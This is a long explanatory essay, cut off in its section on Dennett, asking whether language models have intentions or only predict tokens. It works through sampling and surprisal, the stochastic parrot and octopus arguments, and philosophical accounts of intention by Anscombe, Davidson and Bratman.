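# Do language models have intentions or only predict tokens? What their departures from likely outputs show

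## What does it mean to predict a token, and what is in dispute?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units, using enormous amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They also write poems and stories, often using words that are not the obvious choices. Some people take this as a sign that the model chose those words and so had an intention, meaning an aim that guides what one does. Others answer that learned statistics and a random draw explain every such word. To judge between these views, we need to know what the statistics are and where the random draw happens.

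### From scores to words

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most common English words are a single token, but Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) shows a twelve-word German sentence that splits into 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce, typically has 30,000 to 100,000 entries, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026).

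Take an invented case with a much smaller vocabulary. The text so far is "The moon hung like a", and the model has only four tokens to continue with: lantern, coin, pearl and wound. The last layer of the network gives each of them a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each value by the sum of all four, so that the results add up to one:

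probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

| Token | Score | e^(score) | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| coin | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| pearl | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| wound | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The four probabilities are the model's next-token distribution in this context, and "lantern" is its top choice. A separate step then picks one token, and the people who run the model decide how that step works. It could always take the top choice, but Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners avoid this with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The usual method is sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance equals its probability. Before the draw, a setting called temperature often makes the probabilities more uneven or more even.

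Each sampled token is added to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the longer text. If the token is "wound", the next computation starts from "The moon hung like a wound", and words such as "stitched" or "raw" will probably be more likely than they would have been after "lantern". A reader of the finished line sees an image carried through, but can't tell from the line alone whether anything in the network represented that image before "wound" was sampled.

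The last column of the table gives each token's surprisal, the usual measure of how unlikely a token is. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For "wound" it is −ln 0.10 = 2.30 nats. A certain token has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats. The surprisals of successive tokens add up to the surprisal of the whole passage, so researchers can score text of any length.

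Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its probability. Here that is 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 1.20 + 0.20 × 1.61 + 0.10 × 2.30, or 1.28 nats. With four tokens, entropy can range from zero, when one token has all the probability, to 1.39, when all four are equally likely. The entropy here is therefore close to its maximum.

### What training does to the numbers

Developers begin with pretraining, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951. The player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after each wrong guess. In pretraining, the network similarly predicts the next token, over billions of tokens. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network to lower the surprisal of the token that actually came next.

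Pretraining pushes a network to reproduce the spread of what people wrote, including rare continuations. Suppose the training text held a thousand passages that the network could not tell apart up to "The moon hung like a", and that 400 of them continued with "lantern", 300 with "coin", 200 with "pearl" and 100 with "wound". A network that gave "lantern" a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01 would do very well on the 400 and badly on the other 600, for an average surprisal of 2.78 nats. The lowest average it could reach is 1.28 nats, by assigning probabilities of exactly 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

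This stage produces a base model, trained only to predict text. The assistants that most people use are post-trained models, which have gone through further stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict the tokens of good responses to instructions. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses and makes the one that a person or another model preferred more probable. A last stage rewards the model for correct answers to problems whose solutions can be checked. A post-trained model still computes scores and a next-token distribution, and the next token is still drawn from that distribution, but the probabilities can be very different from the base model's.

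*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the difference by asking the base and post-trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, 200 questions, taking ten answers to each from both versions, and grouping the answers by shared wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the post-trained model's into 3.58. For 28.5% of the questions, all ten of the post-trained model's answers fell into a single group. Grouping by wording may count two phrasings of one idea as different, but *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) grouped generated stories by meaning and also found a substantial drop in variety. A post-trained model may almost never produce a word that its base version produces occasionally, so any claim about which outputs are likely for "the model" has to specify which version it means.

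### The argument and its rival

The case for intentions starts from the gap between "lantern" and "wound". People mostly make it informally; the premises here are a reconstruction.

1. A system that only predicted text would write the most likely word.
2. A language model that is free to be creative often writes a different word.
3. So something in the model, beyond prediction, chose that word.
4. To choose a word in this way is to aim at something. So the model has intentions.

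The opening premise is easy to believe. Even Jurafsky and Martin, in their introductory chapter, describe a model as responding "with the most likely word given the prompt", a simplification that their account of sampling corrects. The argument also rests on more than the fact that outputs vary. A malfunction would be as likely to produce "of" or "Tuesday" as "wound". In a good line, the unlikely word suits the mood of the passage and later lines build on it, which readers would readily call a choice if the poet were human.

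Model-written verse can look deliberately crafted. In *Is It Happening?*, Vechtomova (2026) showed lines of poetry by ChatGPT-4o to another model, Claude Opus 4.6, without naming their source, and asked whether each seemed crafted toward an effect or seemed to have arisen without design. Claude gave the score for "clearly crafted" in 487 of 500 evaluations. This result shows only how the lines looked to another language model, so it leaves open how they were produced.

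On the rival reading, a model can produce a word other than the most likely one without choosing it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that when the same prompt yields different outputs, the cause is random selection from a learned distribution, and that nothing in the process deliberates, weighs the alternatives or commits to one of them. Keshet writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Applied to the moon example, this argument challenges the opening premise. A system that gives "wound" a probability of 0.10 and samples accordingly will write "wound" one time in ten, and will write something other than its most likely word six times in ten, without needing anything beyond prediction. The word is apt because human writers put apt and unexpected images into the training text, and the 0.10 reflects what they wrote.

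Keshet's paper is about moral responsibility, which requires more than intention. On Keshet's account, a responsible agent must take its acts as its own and be able to answer for them. One could grant that no language model is such an agent and still wonder whether a model aims at a word in some weaker sense.

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) support the statistical side with a mathematical result about recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots. They proved that, for any chosen length of text, training a large enough network of this kind to predict the next token produces continuations that no test of limited complexity can tell apart from real ones. If the real documents include poems with carefully developed images, so will the imitations. Coherence over a long passage therefore doesn't prove that a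 system was trained for anything other than prediction.

But the theorem covers only the network's output, not how the network produces it, and a network might do some planning of its own to reproduce the writing of people who plan. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point against people who say "just a next-token predictor". Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a sum is not thinking about either. Similarly, the essay argues, the fact that a network was trained to predict tokens does not settle what it does when it runs. The analogy is a reason not to infer a network's inner workings directly from its training, but it gives no reason to think that training produced intentions.

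The two sides could agree on every number in the moon table. They disagree about whether the computation behind the 0.10 includes a state that represents an image or an effect and steers the words towards it, and whether such a state should be called an intention. Vocabulary can hide how open these questions are. *Intention Collapse* (2026) calls the network's internal state just before the first token an "intention state", and the entropy of the next-token distribution "intention entropy". A statistician would call the same 1.28 nats the uncertainty of a forecast, and the measurement supports either description equally well.

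### Three senses of "unlikely"

The claim that models often write unlikely words is also vague, because it leaves out the standard of likelihood. A word can be unlikely in the sense that it was not the model's own top choice, that it has low probability under a reference distribution (any other standard, such as a base model's probabilities or counts in a body of text), or that it surprises a reader. A word is often unlikely in one of these senses but not in another.

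Suppose a user asks for the moon line in the voice of a battlefield surgeon. The model might now give "wound" a probability of 0.60, making it the top choice, with a surprisal of 0.51 nats. Someone who scores the finished line with the same model but leaves out the request will get the earlier probability of 0.10 and surprisal of 2.30 nats, and may report a large departure from likely text. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, base a theory of good writing on this difference. They argue that as character, plot, diction and theme each rule out more words, the few that satisfy all of them are bound to be improbable by a general standard. Vechtomova is more critical of the same effect, which she calls "the most probable way to be improbable", because a line that looks novel may be entirely predictable for the system that produced it.

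This case is a problem for both readings. The surgeon's "wound" doesn't support the argument for intentions as it stands, because the model wrote its most likely word, as a pure predictor would under the opening premise. Random sampling doesn't explain the word either, because the request moved "wound" from the bottom of the list to the top before any word was sampled. Those who hold the rival reading have to explain how that change happened inside the network.

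The probability a model gives a word can also differ from how strongly readers expect it. Psychologists measure readers' expectations with the cloze task, in which people fill in a missing word in a sentence. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares people's answers, at least a hundred for each of 3,085 sentence openings, with the probabilities from a family of base models called Pythia. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often wrote "hive", while the models' top choice was "swarm". Words that three in four people supplied got a probability of only about 0.25 from the best-matching model. Such a word has a negative log probability of about 0.29 nats by the human count and 1.39 by the model's. The Pythia models were small by 2026 standards, so the size of the gap may be different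 for current models.

The cloze task cannot measure the probability of rare answers. If none of a hundred people offers "wound", its probability might be one in two hundred or one in a million. Partly for this reason, researchers often use a model's probabilities to estimate a reader's expectations, and Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, confirm that these predict reading effort better than cloze counts do. However, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) cites findings that a model can get better at predicting the next word without coming any closer to human predictions.

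For creative language the match is looser still. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, compared the surprisal of metaphorical words in 16 models with human ratings of how novel each metaphor was. The best correlation was about 0.5, which leaves roughly three quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained. On natural texts, larger models tracked the ratings less well than smaller ones of the same family. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) lists expressions that readers judged creative although they scored low on a standard measure of how rare a run of words is. In official prose, Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026), in *Glitter*, point to texts that models predict easily but people cannot understand. In the moon example, "pearl" is only third on the model's list, at 0.20, yet few readers of verse would be surprised by it.

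## Does the stochastic parrot argument rule out intentions?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the statistical reading its best-known slogan. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance), a system that strings together pieces of language from its training text according to how probably they combine, without reference to what they mean. Most of the paper is about other matters, including biased training text and the harm that fluent falsehoods can do. The passage that denies intentions is only a few sentences long, and it relies on an argument that the linguist Emily Bender had made a year earlier with Alexander Koller.

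### What it takes to mean something

The passage denies communicative intention, a notion that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In one of his examples from 1957, a man learns that his wife is too familiar with another man. A photograph could convince him even if someone had left it lying about by accident, but a drawing of the same scene convinces him only if he thinks the person who drew it is trying to tell him something. For Grice, a speaker who means something intends to produce a response in an audience, intends the audience to recognise that aim, and intends this recognition to be part of the reason for the response.

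Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define meaning in terms of communicative intention. In their account, meaning is a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention it can convey. To understand is to get from e to i. Another relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same across contexts. A speaker starts with i and picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits it. The listener gets from the expression to s, then has to guess i from the situation and from what the speaker probably knows and wants. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", a dictionary will not help much, because the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

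In *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, a 2024 WHYY interview for American public radio, Bender applied the distinction to language models. She argued that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, so a model that tracks contexts gets "a shadow" of conventional meaning but nothing of communicative intention.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller support this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. In time, it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

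Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks about B's experiences with it. O has never come across a coconut or a rope, but B used to answer such messages with praise, so O sends "Cool idea, great job!" and A may well accept it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to send, because a useful answer depends on knowing what the words refer to in A's surroundings. Bender and Koller conclude that O never learned meaning and that A alone had made sense of the replies. They also gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

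Bender, Gebru and colleagues extended the conclusion to machine-written text in general. They wrote that such text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The two papers' combined argument has the following steps.

1. To communicate, one needs something to convey and some picture of what the listener knows.
2. A language model learns only from linguistic form, meaning text with nothing attached to show what its writers were trying to do.
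3. No system can learn from form alone how words connect to intentions.
4. So communicative intention does not lie behind a model's text. The model recombines forms from its training data according to their probabilities.
5. The text seems meant because readers imagine an author for whatever they read.

The jump from learning what other people mean to meaning something oneself is small and reasonable. For example, someone who doesn't know what "coconut" refers to can't use the word to tell anybody about coconuts.

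### Do models learn from form alone?

Bender and Koller restricted their argument to systems trained only to predict strings of text, which describes base models but not the assistants of 2026. They acknowledged that a system could conceivably learn meaning if developers added data linking words to something outside language, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend.

In one of their thought experiments, a system receives a large collection of English text and photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which picture. It therefore has no way to answer when someone asks how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Developers now train models on images together with their captions, which supplies that connection between words and pictures.

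Training on human preferences also weakens the premise. Bender and Koller list conversations with notes on whether the exchange succeeded as a possible source of grounding. A rater's choice between two answers in post-training is similar, because it records how a reader responded to a text.

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) mentions training on human ratings but still holds that the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude only manipulate linguistic form. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio offers something like a defence of that position in a line-by-line reading of the 2021 passage. Salvaggio (2026) argues that the company that builds a chatbot has the intention and the model only passes it on. Even so, Salvaggio finds the denial of any model of the reader's mind the hardest part to accept, because an industry tunes these systems to please an imagined reader.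 Training on ratings might only improve how a network words its output, or it might also give the network an internal estimate of what the reader wants, and researchers could tell which only by looking inside the network.

The premise is stronger for base models, which do learn from text alone. But much of that text consists of people sharing thoughts with a listener, in letters, arguments and forum posts. Salvaggio calls this an easy rebuttal and answers that the text keeps the outward shape of communication but loses the intent.

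It is not clear how much a model misses by learning from text alone. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on Java code could not learn to run a program, because the code does not show what programs do with their inputs. Colleagues pointed out that public code is full of unit tests, short passages that state which output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed, but replied that a learner could use the tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They don't explain why the developer would have to do this. A network that learns to predict code also has to predict the unit tests, and working out what the program does is a very good way to predict the stated output.

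English text also contains something like unit tests. When one character in a novel says "Open the window" and another opens it, the text records a request together with its purpose. The opening is itself only described in text, so it doesn't connect the word to an actual window. But it is a trace of intention that a system could learn from, and the premise holds only if there are too few such traces.

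Bender and Koller also argue that no amount of text would be enough, because people form new intentions all the time, and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply to keep up the pretence for ever. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding. A system that has learned the procedure for addition can add numbers it has never seen, without storing the sums. A chatbot of 2026 will also give A sensible advice about the bear. Bender and Koller could put that down to how much advice about bears is on the web, but that explanation would be less convincing if the chatbot also gave sensible advice about an emergency nobody had written about.

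### Stitching, and the mathematics of 2026

How much the stitching claim asserts depends on the size of the pieces. If they are long phrases, the claim can be tested by counting how much model text repeats its sources, as discussed later in connection with creative writing. But in the WHYY interview, Bender described the pieces as "sequences of letters, even, not just words". If the pieces can be as small as single letters, the claim is true of all English writing, so it doesn't distinguish a model from a human writer.

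Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calls the core claim of the stochastic parrot argument "either irrelevant or completely wrong in every detail". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* is milder, and finds the argument refuted on some interpretations and valid on others, because nobody defined it clearly.

The idea of surface recombination had experimental support when Bender and Koller wrote. They describe a test in which BERT, a Google language model from 2018, seemed to follow the reasoning in short arguments. Other researchers then added negated versions of the items so that particular words no longer predicted the answers, and BERT did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that BERT relied on those words in that test, but we can infer little from it about much larger systems built years later with different training.

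The mathematics of late 2026 counts heavily against the view that language models only recombine surface text. Within a few months, AI systems built on language models settled problems that specialists had worked on for decades, and in several cases a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, confirmed the result. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models could not have copied them. A single step that sounds right but doesn't follow ruins a proof, so a system that joined phrases by how often they occur together would almost never produce a long proof in which every step holds. Generating bad proofs in bulk and letting the checker reject them would not help much, because there are far too many possible proofs for that to work unless the candidates are already good. Something in these systems must be sensitive to which statements follow from which.

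The proofs don't show whether a model has communicative intentions, though. Communicative intention involves trying to affect a reader, while a proof's validity depends on how its statements relate to one another. The proof checker handles the same symbols without mistakes, and nobody supposes that it is trying to tell anyone anything. A mathematician can also find a proof and never show it to anyone.

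Bender's own defence of the slogan rests on communicative intent rather than recombination. After Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he and everyone else were stochastic parrots, the comparison with people became a stock reply. Bender granted in the WHYY interview that people reuse phrases they pick up from others, but she answered that they do so with communicative intent, because the phrases mean something to them. If that is the difference, being a parrot does not depend on how original the words are, so a machine could write something wholly original and still be one.

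The claim that model text rests on no model of the world is easier to test by experiment. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of moves. They found a representation of the board in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Salvaggio allows that a language model may represent "its own" world, closed off from ours. He adds that live data make little difference, since the model receives news of a train's departure as more text. His reply is weak for Othello, where the position on the board is all there is to know, but stronger for physical things such as trains and coconuts.

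### What the reader supplies

The last step in the argument explains why a model's text seems to be written with intent even if it wasn't. In her encyclopedia article, Bender illustrates this with ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" and giving ready-made replies to certain keywords. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Bender argues that people always interpret words by asking what the writer must have been trying to convey, rather than taking the meaning from the words alone. This requires them to imagine a writer, and they do so out of habit even when there isn't one.

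The claim that readers imagine a mind behind the text is the best-supported part of the argument. Readers would get the impression that somebody chose "wound" with care whether or not anybody did, so the impression isn't evidence either way. Readers imagine a mind behind a friend's letter by the same process, and in that case they are right. We know ELIZA had no mind because we can read its rules, and Weizenbaum expected anyone who read them to see this too. But no one wrote the rules by which a large language model turns a prompt into probabilities. Bender describes the model's readers as "imagining a mind that isn't there". The psychology of reading supports her claim that they imagine a mind, but her claim that no mind is there still depends on the argument from form.

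Bender and Koller define conventional meaning as belonging to the language that a community shares, so the meaning of a text does not come only from its reader. "Wound" in a machine-written line still has its English meaning. Names that a model makes up fit this account less well, since no community has used them yet, and Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have built an argument on such names. But readers can find meaning in a model's ordinary words without being mistaken, even if the model did not mean it.

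### A metaphor or a hypothesis?

Two of the 2021 authors have since clarified what the phrase covers. According to AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026), Bender told IEEE Spectrum that it referred only to large language models that generate synthetic text, never to all AI. Margaret Mitchell published a post on the subject in March 2026. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell holds that "AI systems" are not stochastic parrots. A chatbot that uses a language model, searches the web and runs code would presumably count as such a system. Mitchell also defends the phrase as a guard against "anthropomorphic traps", the temptation to treat AI as human. The essay accepts that concern but questions whether the original phrase had that purpose.

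In the WHYY interview, Bender called the phrase "stochastic parrot" "a way to make vivid the notion" that these systems do not understand or reason. Bender, Costello and colleagues also treat it as a metaphor in an interview article about its influence on education. Bender does not present it as an empirical hypothesis, and she and Koller describe the underlying argument as a priori, so it should hold whatever experiments show. Their treatment of machine translation is an example. Some systems learn to translate from separate bodies of text in two languages, without paired translations. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever matched those trained on pairs, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested it could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding.

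Benchmark scores and new theorems can't refute an argument built like this, but if a model's successes don't count against the conclusion, its failures can't support it either. GPT-2's answer about the bear then illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. An a priori argument about learning also can't establish what is inside a particular network. If researchers found a state that tracks what the reader knows and showed that it shapes the output, the argument might give a reason not to call that state "meaning", but it would give no reason to deny that the state exists.

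Some of the disagreement is openly about vocabulary. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe computer systems by what people build or use them to do, and to assign agency to the people. A writer who follows this advice will never say that a model intended a word. That is a sensible policy for keeping responsibility with people, but it doesn't change what the network computes.

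In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues deny that steering a model towards a chosen style or topic amounts to communicative intent. They propose telling the two apart by asking whether the system, "or the organization deploying the system", is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is a poor test for intention as Grice understood it, because the writer of an anonymous letter can mean every word without being accountable to anyone. And if a court made a company accountable for its chatbot's statements, the chatbot would pass the test without any change to the network.

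### Intentions without communication

Many ordinary intentions don't meet Grice's conditions. Someone filling in a crossword intends to finish it but isn't trying to get anybody to recognise anything. A poet may decide early in a stanza to end it on "wound", arrange the earlier lines to lead there, and never show the poem to anyone. Bender, Gebru and colleagues deny that model text has communicative intention behind it. Concluding that models have no intentions of any kind would take a further argument, which the octopus story does not supply.

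In fact, the story gives O intentions. O is lonely, cuts the cable to get company, and tries, with some skill, to make A believe that B is still answering. The intention to deceive A isn't communicative in Grice's sense, because it succeeds only as long as A doesn't recognise it. Bender and Koller gave O feelings for the sake of the story, and they don't suggest that language models get lonely. Still, the story is coherent, so a creature could use words to pursue an aim without knowing what any of them refer to.

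The premise about form is even weaker against an aim that concerns form. To steer a line towards "wound", a network would need to represent that word, or a group of related words, before writing it, but it would not need to know what a wound is. Bender and Koller accept that networks learn grammar and similarity between words from text, and a rhyme or a recurring image requires little more. An aim to unsettle the reader would require more, because the network would have to represent the reader's reaction.

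"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) describes language models as stitching text together "haphazardly", which seems to rule out their selecting a word in advance. The argument that a model trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning doesn't support this description, which is a claim about how networks produce text. Researchers can test that claim by looking for a representation of a later word and altering it to see whether the earlier words change. Even if they do change, it would remain open whether the representation is an intention or only one of the things an intention requires.

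## What does a system need in order to intend something?

If a network represented "wound" several words before writing it, and that representation shaped the words in between, whether the network intended to write "wound" would depend on what an intention is. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly with people in mind, and they usually begin by separating three things the word covers. Someone can intend to paint a fence next week, paint it intentionally, and paint it with the intention of pleasing a neighbour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Intention* (2009), the main task is to explain what these three have in common. Most philosophers now do so by treating intention as a state of mind that explains action, but the modern discussion began with the action itself.

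### Reasons the agent can give

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, where the question asks for a reason for acting. In her main example, a man moves a pump handle up and down to pump poisonous water. He pumps the water to fill the tank of a house, and he fills the tank to kill the people who live there. Each of these answers to "Why?" describes the same movement again and gives a further intention in it.

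The question stops applying if he replies that he did not know he was doing the thing. If the pump squeaks and he hasn't noticed, he is making a noise, but not intentionally. The question still applies if he answers "for no particular reason", because someone can doodle intentionally without any further purpose.

An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A poet who writes "wound" may intend to name an injury, or to disturb the reader, without intending to write a word of five letters. Claims about a language model's intentions need to be equally specific about what is intended. Evidence that a model aims to write a particular word would not be evidence that it aims to disturb a reader, because those would be different states.

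Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. The man at the pump can say that he is pumping without looking at his arm. This helps to distinguish two students who both say "I am going to fail this exam". One has not studied and would defend her estimate with evidence. The other means to fail in order to impress someone, and would defend the remark by saying what is good about failing. Anscombe did not treat predicting and intending as opposites. She used "prediction" broadly enough to cover both remarks, and wrote that a prediction expresses an intention when her question "Why?" applies to it.

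Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows how the two kinds of prediction differ. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever goes into the basket. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective's list is wrong, and he should change it. The shopper's list is fine, but he has made a mistake that he can correct only by changing what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit (Thompson 1998, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*). A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas someone with an intention is supposed to make the world fit it.

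A next-token distribution resembles both the detective's list and the shopper's. During training it works like the detective's, because when the prediction and the text differ, training changes the network and leaves the text alone. When the model writes, the distribution helps to produce the text, as the shopper's list helps to fill the basket. But the shopper's list also makes some purchases mistakes. If a model gives "lantern" a probability of 0.40 and "wound" 0.10, neither word would be a mistake by that standard, and the distribution gives no reason to correct either of them afterwards. A state with the shopper's direction of fit would also have to lead later words to make up for an earlier mistake.

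The best-known objection to Anscombe's account of knowledge without observation comes from Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A man presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten legible carbon copies at once, but doubts that he is succeeding. If the tenth sheet is coming out legible, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Anscombe's defenders answer that people can be in the middle of doing something without being sure of finishing it. On their view, the man knows he is making ten copies in the way someone knows she is crossing the road, even if a car might stop her halfway. This answer works fairly well for actions under way but is harder to apply to intentions for next week.

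Anscombe thought that a creature can have intentions without being able to state them. In her view, a cat creeping towards a bird has an aim, though it will never answer the question "Why?". Human intention involves knowledge that one can put into words, but an animal or a machine without such knowledge could still have aims.

### Reasons that cause

Anscombe denied that to call an action intentional is to say that something extra accompanies it, such as an inner act of will. Davidson saw a gap in accounts of this kind, because someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a man might want to please his mother and believe that going to church would please her, but go one Sunday only because a friend is singing. Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason for which someone acts must be the one that caused the action.

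On this account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as a wish, a value or a passing urge, and a belief that the action is of that kind. A cook who adds sage to a stew with the intention of improving it wants a better stew and believes that sage will make it better. If somebody jogs the cook's hand and the sage falls in, the cook still has the want and the belief, but they do not cause the sage to fall in, so the cook does not add it intentionally.

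Similarly, a reader may praise a model's use of "wound" because the word suits the mood of the passage perfectly. That fit is an excellent reason to write the word, but it doesn't establish that anything in the network represented the mood and produced the word for that reason.

Davidson found that a causal link was not enough either. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slackens and the other man falls. The climber's want and belief gave him a reason to loosen his hold and caused him to loosen it, but he never chose to and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Davidson could say only that the reasons must cause the action "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out what that way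 is.

Some philosophers, including Anscombe, think the problem has no solution and take this as a sign that the link between intention and action isn't an ordinary causal one. Others reply that a real intention keeps controlling the movement while it happens. If the rope caught on a rock, a climber who meant to drop his partner would shake it free, while one whose hand had gone slack from nerves would not. This reply is more useful than Davidson's pessimism suggests, because an observer can look for such corrections, even if philosophers can construct stranger cases that it doesn't handle.

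It also affects how to read experiments on networks. If researchers strengthen a representation of "wound" and the word appears in the output, they have found a cause. The effect resembles the slack hand if "wound" appears in the middle of a phrase where it makes no sense, but it looks more like control if the earlier words change so that "wound" fits naturally.

Davidson originally hoped to explain intention using only wants, beliefs and the actions they cause, without a separate state of intending. He gave this up in a 1978 paper because of what he called pure intending. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house without ever deliberating about it, buying wood or taking any other step. There is then no action for the intention to belong to, so it must be a state in its own right. That state presumably also exists when people do act. In Davidson's example, while he writes the "a" in "action",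 he already intends to write the "c". He came to think that this state is an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that people can choose between two options without judging either to be better, for example when the options are identical.

### Intentions as plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman defines an intention by the roles it plays over time. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday. She now has to work out how to get there, and she turns down a dinner on Friday evening because it would conflict with the visit. On Friday she leaves the house and catches a train because of that decision. Unless something important changes, she does not reconsider the visit every morning. A mere wish to see her sister would not reliably have these effects, since she could also wish to stay at home.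 Bratman's later paper *Rational Planning Agency* lists the same roles: plans raise questions about means, filter the possible answers and guide action.

Having intentions places three demands on a planner. Her plans must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, they must be stable, and she must fill in the means when the time comes. Until then, a plan can stay sketchy. In *The Stability of Intentions*, Bratman requires only as much detail as the planner believes she needs by now. On Monday, for example, she may not know which train she will catch. Similarly, a poet might plan to end a stanza on an image of injury and leave the exact word open until the last line.

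People do some things on purpose without seeming to carry out a plan. Someone who sees a friend across the street waves without having planned to. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, distinguishes intending to start one's car later today from intending to start it now, and finds it plausible that anyone who starts a car intentionally has the second kind of intention. But it's hard to see what that kind has to do with planning. The philosopher David Velleman objected more generally that if intentions are plans, there is no obvious reason why every intentional action should involve one. Bratman was prepared to accept that some may not.

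Bratman also argued that people can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand. The player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, but tries for both to improve the chance of hitting one. If the player hits the left target, they do so intentionally. Yet they cannot have intended to hit it in Bratman's sense, because the same reasoning would show that they intended to hit the right one too, and the two plans would be inconsistent. Bratman concluded that an aim weaker than an intention guides each hand. Critics complained that this multiplies states that are almost intentions. The distinction could still be needed for a network that represented two possible rhyme words at once, since both representations might guide the line for a while although the network had not settled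 on either.

Bratman's account is easy to apply to machines because it describes what an intention does, not what it feels like or is made of. Computer scientists noticed this early. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, turned the three jobs into a logical theory meant partly as a specification for artificial agents. Its central rule covers when an agent may drop a goal. In the simplest version, the agent may do so only when it believes that it has reached the goal or that the goal is impossible.

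### A pattern in what a system does

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that looking for the right inner state was a mistake from the start. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described three ways to predict what something will do. One can apply physics to its parts. One can assume that it will work as its design requires, as people do with an alarm clock. Or one can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. (His "intentional" is the philosophers' word for being about something, which covers beliefs and hopes as well as intentions to act.)

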